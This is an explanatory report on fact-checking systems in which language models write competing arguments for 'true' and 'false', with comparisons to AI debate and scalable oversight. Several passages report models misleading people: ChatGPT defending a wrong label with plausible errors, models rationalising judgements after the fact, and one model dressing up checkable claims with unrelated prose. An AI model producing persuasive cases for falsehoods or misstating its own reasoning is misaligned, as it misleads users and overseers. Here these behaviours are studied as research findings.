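# Verifying a Claim by Arguing for Both Labels, and How This Compares with Debate

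## What does it mean to verify a claim by arguing for both labels?

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a claim is true, usually using relevant documents. Fact-checkers at organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact do this by hand. Researchers have tried for years to automate parts of it, and most recent attempts use large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to generate text. In the most common approach, the model reads the claim and some documents and gives a verdict. In a smaller group of systems, the model writes one explanation of why the claim is true and another of why it is false. The system then compares the two explanations to reach a verdict.

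The procedure looks much like debate, a method AI safety researchers have proposed for supervising AI systems. In debate, two models defend opposite answers in front of a judge. One difference is that in a typical fact-checking system, neither side reads the other's argument.

### The usual pipeline

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides fact-checking into four stages: claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. Claim detection means picking out statements worth checking. Work on arguing for both labels mostly takes the claim as given and starts with the evidence.

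*Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) illustrates the remaining stages with the claim that the director of the film *Legend* is English. Retrieval finds one statement that Brian Helgeland directed the film and another that he holds only US citizenship. The verdict is *false*, and the justification is that the director is American. Systems choose the verdict from a fixed list of veracity labels, which may have two entries (true and false), three (with *half true* in the middle) or the six grades that PolitiFact uses, from "pants-fire" to "true".

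Only 31% of papers that set out to automate fact-checking included document retrieval, according to a count cited in *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what fact-checkers need from such tools. Retrieval made a large difference when Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested ChatGPT on 200 deliberately difficult claims, half of them true. Its verdicts were right 59.5% of the time without documents and 78.0% with ten paragraphs from Wikipedia in the prompt. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM*, point out that Wikipedia is credible but covers breaking news poorly, while online comments and other unverified material are more current but may be wrong.

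### Where a direct verdict can go wrong

A model gives a direct verdict when someone simply asks whether the claim is true. Si and colleagues ended their prompt for this with "is the claim true? Explain in a short paragraph." The user gets one verdict and one explanation supporting it, whether or not the verdict is correct.

Some systems are designed to decide the verdict first and then pass it to the component that writes the explanation, which Eldifrawi and colleagues call the "Veracity-Then-Justification" pipeline. This is meant to make the two agree, because systems that kept the tasks separate could produce explanations that contradicted their own verdicts. However, agreement between the verdict and the explanation is not evidence that either is correct. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) still uses this design, in a "verdict-anchored" pipeline that writes whole fact-checking articles.

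An example from Si and colleagues shows how easily a model can defend a wrong label. The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why it was false that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons, although this claim is true. ChatGPT wrote that proposals for future missions meant more than one spacecraft had visited, and that a total of 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". These mistakes are easy to catch, but a reader might well miss a subtler one on an unfamiliar subject. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. Accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong is called overreliance.

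Some evidence suggests that models' explanations also misstate what influenced the decision. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), researchers altered the labels attached to texts that language models were judging, and the models frequently rationalised their judgements after the fact. The tests covered only summaries, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so this is only weak evidence about fact-checking.

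The other weakness is that when the documents disagree, a direct verdict can drift towards whatever most of them assert. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model*, call this majority bias, and they built their system, L-Defense, largely to counter it. Sources disagree often enough for this to matter. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, collected web pages on 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already settled. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 of the claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287. They note that a majority vote among the passages fails whenever misleading sources outnumber reliable ones.

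The majority may even consist of copies of a single report. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 news articles and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article at another outlet. It also tested four language models on false claims about invented people, presented either in a single report or in three identical reprints. With three reprints instead of one report, the share of false claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both fairly small models. For the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant, but the model accepted all the false claims when the three reports were worded differently. Because the people were invented, the models had almost nothing except the reports to go on, and they would have been less likely to accept a false claim about a well-known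 fact.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found something similar with 13 models and pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and things. When choosing between two sources, most of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. When the researchers showed the social media version twice, every model favoured it, even if both copies carried the same user's name. Crediting a single copy to two users had far less effect. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. They had to choose between two options without step-by-step reasoning, so a model allowed to reason might do better.

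### Arguing for *true*, then for *false*

The alternative takes the choice of label away from the model while it is writing. It has three steps:

1. The model receives the claim, the evidence and the label *true*, and explains why the claim is true.
2. The model receives the claim, the evidence and the label *false*, and explains why the claim is false.
3. A judge compares the two explanations and decides.

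In each of the first two steps, the model has to argue for an assigned label, whether or not that label is correct. This can require only a small change to the prompt. Si and colleagues replaced their question with an instruction to "explain in a short paragraph why the claim is true", and then repeated the instruction with "false" in place of "true". The judge in the last step may be a person, the same language model, or a smaller model trained for the job.

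Wang and colleagues assume that reports on the side of the truth tend to be more informative and sounder, so the explanation that draws on them should be better. They give the example of a false claim about contaminated sea salt from the Chinese social network Sina Weibo. Three reports supported the claim, two with brief remarks about salt and cancer and one by merely repeating it. One detailed report disputed it. Counting the reports would favor the claim three to one, but if the best case for each side is compared, the detailed report could outweigh the other three.

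A drawback of this method is that the model must argue for the wrong label whenever a claim is simply true or simply false. The accuracy of the verdict then depends on whether the judge can tell which argument is wrong.

In one example of such a pair, from L-Defense, the claim was that the US Supreme Court had ruled against Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, on impeachment. The claim came from a blog post that spread widely in December 2019, during Donald Trump's first impeachment. Snopes rated it false because the post's story did not support its headline. L-Defense did not have access to the Snopes article and used sentences from news reports, many of them about events in the autumn of 2020.

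In the case for *true*, ChatGPT noted that Pelosi had called Amy Coney Barrett, Trump's nominee to the court, an "illegitimate Supreme Court justice" and had not ruled out impeaching Trump again to delay the Senate in filling the vacancy. It concluded from this hostility that the court had probably ruled against Pelosi, although nothing in the passage describes a ruling. In the case for *false*, ChatGPT listed what the sentences covered (Joe Biden's position on adding justices, a coming hearing on Obamacare, and a decision about the president's financial records) and observed that none reported a ruling on impeachment. L-Defense's verdict was *false*.

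Most readers would choose the same way, since one explanation has no evidence of the ruling itself. But finding no report of an event is weak evidence if the search was poor. The same paper also gives the example of a claim that lions killed and ate a suspected poacher near South Africa's Kruger National Park in February 2018. The case for *false* again said that no sentence reported the event, and the case for *true* again relied on circumstantial material, this time about poaching in the area. L-Defense correctly labelled the claim true, but a judge who had learned from the Pelosi example to trust the side that reports finding nothing would have got it wrong.

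### Names for the method, and some terms

The method has no settled name. Wang and colleagues call it "defense-based inference", and a footnote in the group's 2026 paper explains "defense" as debate-style reasoning between competing viewpoints. Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2024) use the term contrastive arguments in *Retrieval Augmented Fact Verification by Synthesizing Contrastive Arguments*, and Si and colleagues use contrastive explanations. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) call it conflicting reasoning in *CRAVE*. *ART* (2026) uses "support" and "attack" arguments, and a model decides which is stronger. The name of the task also varies between fake news detection, fact verification and claim verification. This report uses "competing explanations" for all of these methods, meaning two texts about one claim, one arguing that it is true and the other that it is false.

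Several other terms come from research on debate. The judge is the person or model that reads the arguments and decides. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers, try to persuade the judge, and write rebuttals, which are replies to each other's arguments. Si and colleagues liken their pair of explanations to a single-turn debate, which has no rebuttals. In consultancy, the usual comparison condition, one model argues for one assigned answer with no opponent. In double consultancy, the judge reads two such one-sided cases, written independently of each other. Double consultancy is the closest of these arrangements to competing explanations. The wider aim of debate research is scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check.

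An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of an automatic system, such as the retrieved evidence, and reruns the rest to see how much that part contributed. Macro-F1 scores such a system from 0 to 100 and counts every label equally, however rare. For each label, precision P is the share of the system's uses of that label that are correct, and recall R is the share of claims deserving the label that receive it. The label's F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the average F1 over all labels, times 100.

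Researchers use macro-F1 because some labels are much more common than others. Of the 611 conflicted claims that Ge and colleagues collected, 486 were false. A program that always answered "false" would be right on almost 80% of them, but its macro-F1 would be about 44 because its F1 for *true* is zero. Not all papers compute macro-F1 the same way. The figures in Yue and colleagues fit a formula that averages precision and recall across labels before combining them. An older system, CofCED, scores 52.0 in Yue and colleagues' table and 51.1 in Wang and colleagues' table on the same data, so small differences between papers mean little.

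### Three separate questions

Whether arguing for both labels "works" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

To test whether machine verdicts improve, most papers on the method compare a system's labels with those of professional fact-checkers.

Testing whether reading both explanations improves human verdicts requires experiments that compare people who read both before judging the claim with people who read only one explanation or the sources themselves. Success with machine verdicts would not show that human verdicts improve, since a trained model may pick up patterns in the two texts that no reader would notice.

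Would the method still work on claims that the judge cannot check? A reader who doubted the story about Pelosi could have looked up the court's decisions and found no such ruling. Scalable oversight is about cases where the judge cannot make such a check and must rely mostly on the arguments.

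## How does a system build the two explanations and choose between them?

L-Defense is convenient to follow from beginning to end because Wang and colleagues published its formulas, prompts and training settings. In 2026 they published a successor, G-Defense, which keeps the same plan but applies it separately to each part of a complicated claim.

L-Defense first sorts sentences from news reports into evidence for *true* and evidence for *false*. A large language model then writes the two explanations. The researchers used either ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) or the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for this, without further training. For the sorting and the verdict, they trained versions of RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019 that turns text into lists of numbers.

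L-Defense takes its evidence from two existing datasets rather than searching for its own. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022) built both for an earlier system, CofCED, in *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection*. RAWFC has 2,012 claims from Snopes with three labels (*true*, *half* and *false*), and LIAR-RAW has 12,590 claims from PolitiFact with six. The researchers searched Google for each Snopes claim's keywords and took the top 30 reports. They then removed fact-checking sites and anything published after the fact-check, so that a system couldn't find the answer in its evidence. This left an average of 21 reports and about 155 sentences per claim, none of them verified.

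In RAWFC, Yang and colleagues merged two Snopes ratings, "mixture" and "unproven", into the label *half*. Wang and colleagues take *half* to mean that a claim has both true and false aspects, which fits "mixture" but not "unproven".

### Sorting the evidence

One report may contain material for both sides, so L-Defense splits the reports into sentences. RoBERTa turns the claim into a vector (a list of numbers) h_c and each sentence into a vector h_x. L-Defense then joins these two vectors with their product and their difference, both taken number by number:

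u = [h_c; h_c × h_x; h_c − h_x; h_x]

The product and the difference make it easier to detect how the sentence relates to the claim. A small neural network uses u to calculate a true score s⁺ and a false score s⁻, which sum to one. A high true score should mean that the sentence suggests the claim is true.

These scores alone would rank the sentences badly. A sentence that has nothing to do with the claim still gets two scores that sum to one, and it may lean towards one side by accident. L-Defense therefore also gives each sentence an attention weight for each side, which measures how much the sentence matters compared with all the others. For the true side, a second small network gives each sentence x a number g⁺(x), and the weight is

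α⁺(x) = exp(g⁺(x)) / Σ exp(g⁺(x′)),

where the sum runs over all the sentences for that claim. The weights for the true side therefore sum to one. The false side has its own network and its own weights, α⁻. The score that L-Defense uses for ranking is the product of the two numbers, α⁺s⁺ for the true side and α⁻s⁻ for the false side.

An invented example with three sentences shows the effect:

| Sentence | True score × weight | Result | False score × weight | Result |
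|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Total | | 0.54 | | 0.43 |

Sentence B ranks first on the true side because it has more weight, although A has a much higher true score. On the false side, C ranks first and B second. L-Defense keeps the ten best sentences for each side, and a sentence like B can enter both lists. For a claim with ten sentences or fewer, the two lists would contain the same sentences in a different order.

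### Learning from the claim's label alone

L-Defense learns only from the label of the whole claim, without labels for which sentences support which side. CofCED was also trained to find evidence sentences. To label these, Yang and colleagues compared every sentence with the fact-checkers' written justification and marked the ones closest to it in wording and meaning.

It can do this because the sentence scores add up to a score for the claim. The totals in the table, 0.54 and 0.43, are the claim's true score s_c⁺ and false score s_c⁻. They need not sum to one, because each side has its own weights. During training, L-Defense compares the false and true scores, in that order, with a target of (1, 0) for a claim labeled false, (0.5, 0.5) for one labeled half-true and (0, 1) for one labeled true. For PolitiFact's six labels, the researchers counted "pants-fire", "false" and "barely-true" as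 false, and "mostly-true" and "true" as true.

The first of two training losses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

L_KL = p⁻ log(p⁻/s_c⁻) + p⁺ log(p⁺/s_c⁺),

where p⁻ and p⁺ are the two target numbers and a term with a target of zero drops out. For a true claim this leaves −log(s_c⁺). With the totals from the table and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.62 if the claim is true, 0.84 if it is false and only 0.04 if it is half true. If the label is in fact *true*, training will change the networks so that the true total rises. That can happen in two ways: sentences get higher true scores, or weight moves to sentences whose true scores are already high.

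Wang and colleagues thought that this loss connected the scores too weakly to the claim itself, so they added a second one. A classifier receives the claim's vector and the two totals, and predicts *false*, *half* or *true*. The loss L_cls is −log of the probability that it gives to the correct label. Training minimises a mixture of the two,

L = γL_cls + (1 − γ)L_KL,

with γ set to 0.9 for RAWFC and 0.5 for LIAR-RAW. This classifier's verdict is temporary. After training, L-Defense keeps the ranking of the sentences and gets its actual verdict elsewhere.

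Training on the claim's label alone requires no written fact-check, but a "true score" can come to reflect anything that distinguishes sentences about true claims from sentences about false ones, including their subject as well as their support for the claim. If most training claims about vaccines were false, the system could learn to give a high false score to any sentence about vaccines. Wang and colleagues defend the sorting mainly with worked cases and the accuracy of the finished system, which is indirect evidence about individual sentences.

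The sorting went fairly well in one of these cases, the claim that Barack Obama's administration was to blame for the shortage of N95 masks and other protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Snopes rated the claim a mixture, because the federal stockpile had run down during the 2009 swine flu outbreak but the Trump administration had also failed to refill it. The top sentence on the true side was about a senior Trump official blaming mismanagement after the swine flu. Another was about the size of the stock, which was about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks needed in a severe pandemic. The false side included accusations that Trump was shifting the blame to a president who had left office three years earlier. These count against the claim, but they are more about Trump's motives than about masks.

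L-Defense had poor evidence on the claim that a Harvard study had proved that Apple deliberately slows down old iPhones to sell new ones. The sentences for *false* covered the Apple Watch's health features, a new camera and a study of employee performance. L-Defense answered *false*, but Snopes had rated the claim as mixed. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the system's errors on the RAWFC test claims to poor evidence of this kind.

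### Majority bias

Keeping two lists is meant to reduce majority bias, the tendency to follow whatever most of the reports repeat. Wang and colleagues accuse CofCED of treating the majority opinion as the justification, which is a little harsh because CofCED does not count how many reports hold each view. It selects up to 12 reports for each RAWFC claim and scores their sentences for relevance to the claim, richness of information and importance within the report, with a penalty for repeating sentences it has already chosen. But it puts all the chosen sentences into a single list and reserves no part of it for the less common view, so if nine reports in ten repeat a rumour, most of the list may repeat it too. L-Defense reserves ten places for each side, even when one side has far more support in the reports.

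To measure the bias, Wang and colleagues checked how typical the chosen sentences were. They used Sentence-BERT, a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together, and counted two sentences as similar if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. If a system chooses k sentences out of m, and nᵢ of the m resemble the i-th choice, then the measure for that claim is

r = (1/k) Σ (nᵢ/m).

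The average over the RAWFC test claims was 0.32 for CofCED and 0.22 for L-Defense. Claims in that test set have 157 sentences on average. For a claim with that many, a sentence chosen by CofCED would resemble about 50 of them, and one chosen by L-Defense about 35.

The difference is in the right direction, but the measure is crude. Similarity depends heavily on topic, so "the salt is contaminated" and "the salt is not contaminated" could easily count as similar. Irrelevant sentences would also get a low score, and the sentences about the Apple Watch are probably quite unlike the rest of the coverage of slow iPhones. Wang and colleagues add that human annotators found CofCED's output less informative, but those annotators were comparing extracted sentences with ChatGPT's prose. A more direct test would take claims that most of the reports get wrong and count how often each system follows the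 reports.

The quota in L-Defense keeps the minority view from being crowded out, but L-Defense, unlike CofCED, does not penalize repetition. Identical sentences get identical scores, so copies of one agency report could fill all ten places on a side and look like separate sources.

One could also leave the evidence as it is and warn the model. *ConflictScore* (2026), a paper on how language models handle contradictory documents, uses a prompt instructing the model to put accuracy above "simply agreeing with the majority of sources". This is far easier than training a sorter, but the model still receives the evidence in its original proportions and has to correct for them.

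### Writing a case for each label

L-Defense then gives the language model the claim, one label and the ten sentences for that label. It prompts the model for "a streamlined rationale" for the reasoning from the claim to the label, with a warning that the sentences "are mixed with noise". It never prompts the model to explain why a claim is half true.

Each prompt comes with a longer set of standing instructions, which say that the model need not rely entirely on the sentences or mention which of them it used, and that it should write fewer than 200 words. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, to 0.8 so that the model could combine the evidence freely with its own knowledge. Readers therefore cannot trace a statement in an explanation back to a source. Another problem is that ChatGPT may have been trained on the fact-checks that Yang and colleagues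 removed from the evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest in the 2026 paper that GPT-3.5 may do well on these claims without any evidence because it has encountered similar ones before.

Under the standing instructions, the explanation should also let people determine whether the claim is true. This is reasonable when the model receives the correct label but impossible when it receives the wrong one, because it must argue for the label it received.

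Wang and colleagues call this step abductive reasoning, a term from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, Peirce meant the forming of explanatory hypotheses. Someone observes something surprising, notices that it would be expected if some hypothesis were true, and so has a reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. L-Defense treats the label as the observation and asks the model for reasons that would make it expected. Today most philosophers use the term to mean inferring that the best available explanation is true, which is closer to how L-Defense later chooses between the two explanations.

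The comparison with Peirce fails in one respect, because Peirce started from a fact, whereas at least one of the two labels here is wrong. The group's earlier work avoided this difficulty by supplying the correct label. In *Beneath the Surface*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2023) used almost the same prompt to explain why an internet meme was harmful or harmless, and they also called it abductive reasoning. They argued that supplying the correct label would reduce invented content and filter out invalid rationales. A few months later, in *Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked for a rationale for each label, regardless of which was correct. L-Defense does the same for news claims. A system that judges new claims has to work this way because nobody knows their labels yet, but it loses the protection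 that the correct label gave.

A well-known philosophical objection to inferring the best explanation also applies here. The best explanation anyone has thought of may still be "the best of a bad lot", Bas van Fraassen's phrase, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) discusses. Both explanations can be wrong even when there are only two labels, because a correct label can come with a bad argument. In the iPhone case, Snopes found that some software updates do slow down phones with worn batteries, and that Apple said this was to prevent sudden shutdowns. Neither of ChatGPT's explanations involved batteries. The explanation for *true* relied on Harvard's reputation, and the one for *false* was that the sentences were irrelevant.

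Wang and colleagues discuss in an appendix what happens when all the evidence is on one side. If nothing supports *true*, the ten places on the true side go to sentences that are neutral or support *false*. The model still has to argue for *true*, and Wang and colleagues expect its argument to be inconsistent or untenable, which should make the verdict easy. This is plausible for a weak model with poor material, but a stronger model might produce a respectable argument from the same sentences.

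Because the model writes for an assigned label, its text is a case for that label, not a report of how anyone reached a decision. In L-Defense, ChatGPT writes the explanations before any decision is made, and a different model then decides. Even when a model explains its own answer, the explanation may not match how it reached that answer, as the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) gives an example from computer code, in which a model made short, correct claims that a program could check but surrounded them with fluent prose about unrelated algorithms.

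### Reaching a verdict

The deciding model is a larger version of RoBERTa. It receives a single text made up of the claim, the explanation for *false* and the explanation for *true*, always in that order and with markers between them. From this it calculates one vector v, and a small network turns v into a probability for each label:

p = softmax(MLP(v)).

MLP is the small network, and softmax makes its outputs positive and sum to one. The verdict is the label with the highest probability. RAWFC has three possible verdicts and LIAR-RAW has all six. The researchers trained the model on the fact-checkers' labels for 1,612 claims from RAWFC and 10,065 from LIAR-RAW. The loss is again −log of the probability of the correct label.

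A small model makes the final decision because, in earlier research, large language models analysed news well but gave less accurate verdicts than small models trained for the task. That research dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models. In the developers' own tests of this system, accuracy fell sharply when ChatGPT made the final decision instead.

The model that chooses between the two explanations is an ordinary text classifier. Wang and colleagues describe this step as a defense between the explanations, but no part of the model scores each one for quality and compares the scores. Because the classifier reads everything together, it can relate a statement in one explanation to a statement in the other. It can also reach many correct verdicts without weighing any arguments, by using shortcuts such as how firmly ChatGPT writes "there is no evidence".

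The classifier does not receive the news sentences either, so it cannot detect when ChatGPT omits or misreports the most important one. The researchers trained the two RoBERTa models separately, so a wrong verdict does not change which sentences L-Defense selects in the sorting step.

### The explanation that the reader sees

L-Defense chooses which explanation to publish only after it reaches a verdict. If the verdict is *true* or *false*, it shows the explanation for that label. If the verdict is *half*, it shows both, under the headings "What's true" and "What's false". It groups PolitiFact's finer labels as it did in training, so a claim rated "barely-true" appears with only the explanation for *false*.

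The system rated the claim about the masks *half*, as Snopes did, so readers would see both explanations. "What's true" described the official's accusation and the small stockpile. "What's false" was an argument that the whole claim lacked support, because the sentences criticised Trump for shifting the blame but gave no concrete evidence that Obama's administration had caused the shortage. Snopes more usefully placed part of the blame on the next administration for not refilling the stockpile. Showing two one-sided texts together does not tell the reader which part of a claim is true and which part is false, because the model wrote each one to settle the whole claim.

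When L-Defense's verdict is *true* or *false*, the reader gets one label and one explanation supporting it, just as with a direct verdict. The explanation always agrees with the label because L-Defense selects the one that matches. When the verdict is wrong, the reader therefore sees the case for the wrong label and doesn't see the opposing case, which L-Defense has already written.

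## How do other systems generate and compare the two cases?

L-Defense gives each side its own ten sentences of evidence and trains a small model to compare the two explanations. Other systems give both sides the same evidence, split the claim into parts before arguing about it, or use no documents and arrange the arguments in a tree. They also differ in whether the judge was trained on labelled claims, which matters a good deal.

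### Giving both sides the same documents

RAFTS, built by Yue and colleagues, searches a collection such as Wikipedia with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. A second model reorders the top 20 by meaning and keeps five. There is no sorting step, so a language model reads the same five documents in two separate runs, writing a few sentences for the claim in one and a few against it in the other. The model is instructed to say so if the documents offer nothing for one side, whereas L-Defense always requires a case.

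The same language model then acts as judge, without further training. Its prompt contains up to ten examples, which are the training claims closest in meaning to the new one, each with a supporting argument, a refuting argument and the correct label. The new claim follows in the same format, with the label left blank. The examples show which labels went with similar pairs of arguments, which should help with fine distinctions such as that between PolitiFact's "barely-true" and "half-true". The prompt leaves out the five documents, so the judge cannot check the arguments against them.

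Yue and colleagues tested RAFTS on three datasets: LIAR, which has PolitiFact claims with six labels; RAWFC, which has Snopes claims; and ANTiVax, which has tweets about COVID-19 vaccines labelled true or false. With GPT-3.5 as writer and judge, RAFTS had F1 scores of 42.0 on LIAR, 57.3 on RAWFC and 89.7 on ANTiVax. The best of the eight baselines, HiSS, scored 37.5, 53.9 and 85.3. HiSS has GPT-3.5 break a claim into questions and answer them one at a time. RAFTS also beat HiSS when RAFTS used the much smaller Mistral 7B, though only by 0.1 points on ANTiVax.

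These figures fit an F1 formula that gives every system in the comparison a higher score than the usual macro-F1 would, so the ranking is fair. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the two arguments, because RAFTS adds retrieved documents, worked examples and opposing arguments to GPT-3.5 all at once, and Yue and colleagues did not test a version without the arguments.

CRAVE also writes both cases from one body of evidence, but its method of finding that evidence is more elaborate. Zheng and colleagues designed it for claims that require facts from several Wikipedia articles and often refer to people or things without naming them, as in "the director of the film". A language model first uses a chain of questions to identify who or what the claim is about. CRAVE then looks up each name and takes the first two paragraphs of the article, plus any other paragraphs that BM25 ranks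 highly.

The language model next explains why the claim is true and, separately, why it is false. The prompt specifies the same four kinds of analysis each time: direct evidence, the meaning of words and how they relate, language patterns, and logical reasoning "strictly from the evidence". The model then reads both explanations and makes a preliminary judgement.

A small trained model, RoBERTa, makes the final decision. It reads the claim with each explanation separately, starting with the one that fits the preliminary judgement, and calculates a prediction from each. The final prediction is a weighted average,

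p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂,

where the two weights sum to one. CRAVE learns the weights in training, so it can learn how far to trust the language model's preference. Unlike the classifier in L-Defense, RoBERTa never relates a sentence in one explanation to a sentence in the other. Only the language model compares the two directly.

Zheng and colleagues used two sets of claims based on Wikipedia. HOVER has claims that need two, three or four "hops", or steps from one fact to the next, and FEVEROUS has a wider mix. They ran each test once with the correct evidence supplied and once with evidence that the system had to find. CRAVE beat all seven baselines in both settings. When it had to find the evidence, it led the best baseline by 0.4 points on two-hop claims and by 5 to 9 points on three-hop claims, four-hop claims and FEVEROUS. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the full system and of two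 reduced versions.

| Version | HOVER, 2 hops | HOVER, 3 hops | HOVER, 4 hops | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct evidence supplied** | | | | |
| Full system | 77.9 | 75.9 | 72.9 | 93.6 |
| RoBERTa reads the evidence, no explanations | 70.4 | 68.1 | 70.3 | 92.6 |
| Language model's preliminary judgement is final | 73.1 | 62.7 | 59.1 | 82.5 |
| **System finds the evidence** | | | | |
| Full system | 69.8 | 69.6 | 65.8 | 75.0 |
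| RoBERTa reads the evidence, no explanations | 46.3 | 52.7 | 49.2 | 47.7 |
| Language model's preliminary judgement is final | 68.1 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 69.4 |

Without explanations, RoBERTa did fairly well on clean evidence, coming within a point of the full system on FEVEROUS, but it did about as well as guessing when the evidence contained irrelevant paragraphs. The explanations therefore seem to help largely by filtering out irrelevant material. A single neutral summary might do that just as well, but Zheng and colleagues did not test one.

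Another of their experiments suggests that RoBERTa hardly needs the second explanation. The paper describes the versions it tested very briefly, but one apparently passed RoBERTa only the explanation the language model preferred, and an otherwise similar version passed it both. The version with one explanation was more accurate on three of the four sets, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. The language model had already read both explanations before RoBERTa received any, so this result isn't evidence against comparing them at that earlier stage.

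The main figures for the two settings also come from separately trained copies of RoBERTa. The copy trained on correct evidence scored only 57% to 67% when CRAVE found the evidence itself. A judge can evidently come to depend on the kind of explanation it was trained on.

### Sorting the evidence into two piles

Kumar, Mazumder and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the fact-checking performance of language models*, also separate the evidence for each side, as L-Defense does, but sort it more simply. They use a language model to label each evidence sentence as supporting or refuting the claim, a task known as entailment. The same model then condenses the sentences on each side into a justification. If one side has no sentences, the model writes that justification from its own knowledge. A trained model then predicts the verdict from the claim and the two justifications.

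This system has no attention weights and no ten-sentence limit, so it doesn't exclude evidence for ranking low. However, it must assign every sentence, even an irrelevant one, to exactly one side, so a sentence can no longer be used for both.

Kumar and colleagues tried five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to write justifications, using the same two datasets as L-Defense. The best results came from Llama 3.1's justifications with a small model as judge. This combination reached a macro-F1 of 88 on RAWFC, where L-Defense scored 61, and 54 on LIAR-RAW, where RAFTS scored 42. The LIAR-RAW comparison is rough, because RAFTS took its documents from Wikipedia and its score was calculated with the formula that gives higher scores.

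Removing either justification lowered macro-F1. Without the supporting one, it fell from 88 to 77 on RAWFC and from 54 to 37 on LIAR-RAW. Without the refuting one, it fell to 80 on RAWFC and 49 on LIAR-RAW. With only the claim, the judge scored 46 and 24. On RAWFC, a judge that read just one justification still did far better than L-Defense did with two explanations.

One reason to be careful with these scores is that Kumar and colleagues used what they call the datasets' "gold" evidence sentences. If these are the sentences that Yang and colleagues marked for training CofCED, the fact-checkers' justifications helped to choose them. L-Defense didn't have those justifications, and a system checking a new claim wouldn't either.

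The results on claims without evidence are stranger. Most claims in LIAR-RAW have no gold sentences, so Llama wrote both justifications from its own knowledge. The system still scored 48 on these claims, well above L-Defense's score on the whole dataset. PolitiFact's articles may have been in Llama's training data, but that can't fully explain the score, because Llama scored only 20 on LIAR-RAW when Kumar and colleagues prompted it directly for a verdict. Until another group repeats the experiment, a score of 88 is weak evidence of how well two opposing justifications work.

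The judge may also have learned shortcuts. One claim was that Florida Democrats had "just voted to impose Sharia law on women". When prompted to write the supporting justification, Llama declined and then repeatedly offered other help. The judge correctly labeled the claim "pants-fire", but it might have done so because it had learned that Llama refuses to defend absurd claims.

Judges without training did badly in tests by Kumar and colleagues, who prompted each of the five language models to give a verdict from its own pair of justifications. The models scored between 24 and 43 on RAWFC, and all five did better when they read the evidence sentences instead, scoring between 40 and 59. RAFTS also uses an untrained judge but gets much better results, possibly because its worked examples show the judge how to read a pair of justifications.

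Training did not reliably solve the problem either. The researchers fine-tuned all five models in two ways to act as judges, and on RAWFC nine of the ten resulting judges scored lower with the justifications than with the evidence sentences. The exception was a version of Llama that rose from 65 to 82. Most of the impressive results came from the two small judges, RoBERTa and XLNet, which the researchers could not test on the evidence sentences because the text was often too long for them.

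### Splitting the claim first

A claim may contain several assertions, and an explanation that addresses only one can leave the rest unexamined. This happened when L-Defense checked a Sina Weibo rumour about nuclear waste water and sea salt. Its explanation, based on the one detailed report, was that salt does not come only from the sea. It did not cover whether the water was being discharged or whether it would affect salt production.

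G-Defense, which Wang and colleagues developed to correct this, begins by having a language model split the claim. The rumour became five sub-claims:

1. The contaminated water will spread widely in the ocean.
2. It contains harmful radioactive substances that persist in the environment.
3. The contamination significantly affects the production of sea salt.
4. Current purification and monitoring cannot ensure that the salt is safe.
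5. Sea salt is the only source of salt.

The language model then decides which sub-claims depend on others. Here, sub-claim 3 depends on 1 and 2, since the water can hardly affect salt production unless it spreads and stays radioactive. The whole claim depends on 3, 4 and 5. The result is a dependency graph, in which arrows show which claims depend on which. Earlier systems also split claims into parts, but they checked each part separately.

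For each sub-claim, G-Defense retrieves the five sentences closest to it in meaning from the news reports. From these, GPT-3.5 writes one explanation of why the sub-claim is true and another of why it is false, so there are ten explanations for the rumour. Unlike L-Defense, G-Defense doesn't sort the sentences by side or reserve ten places for each. If all five retrieved sentences repeat a rumour, GPT-3.5 has to argue for *false* using those sentences or what it learned in training.

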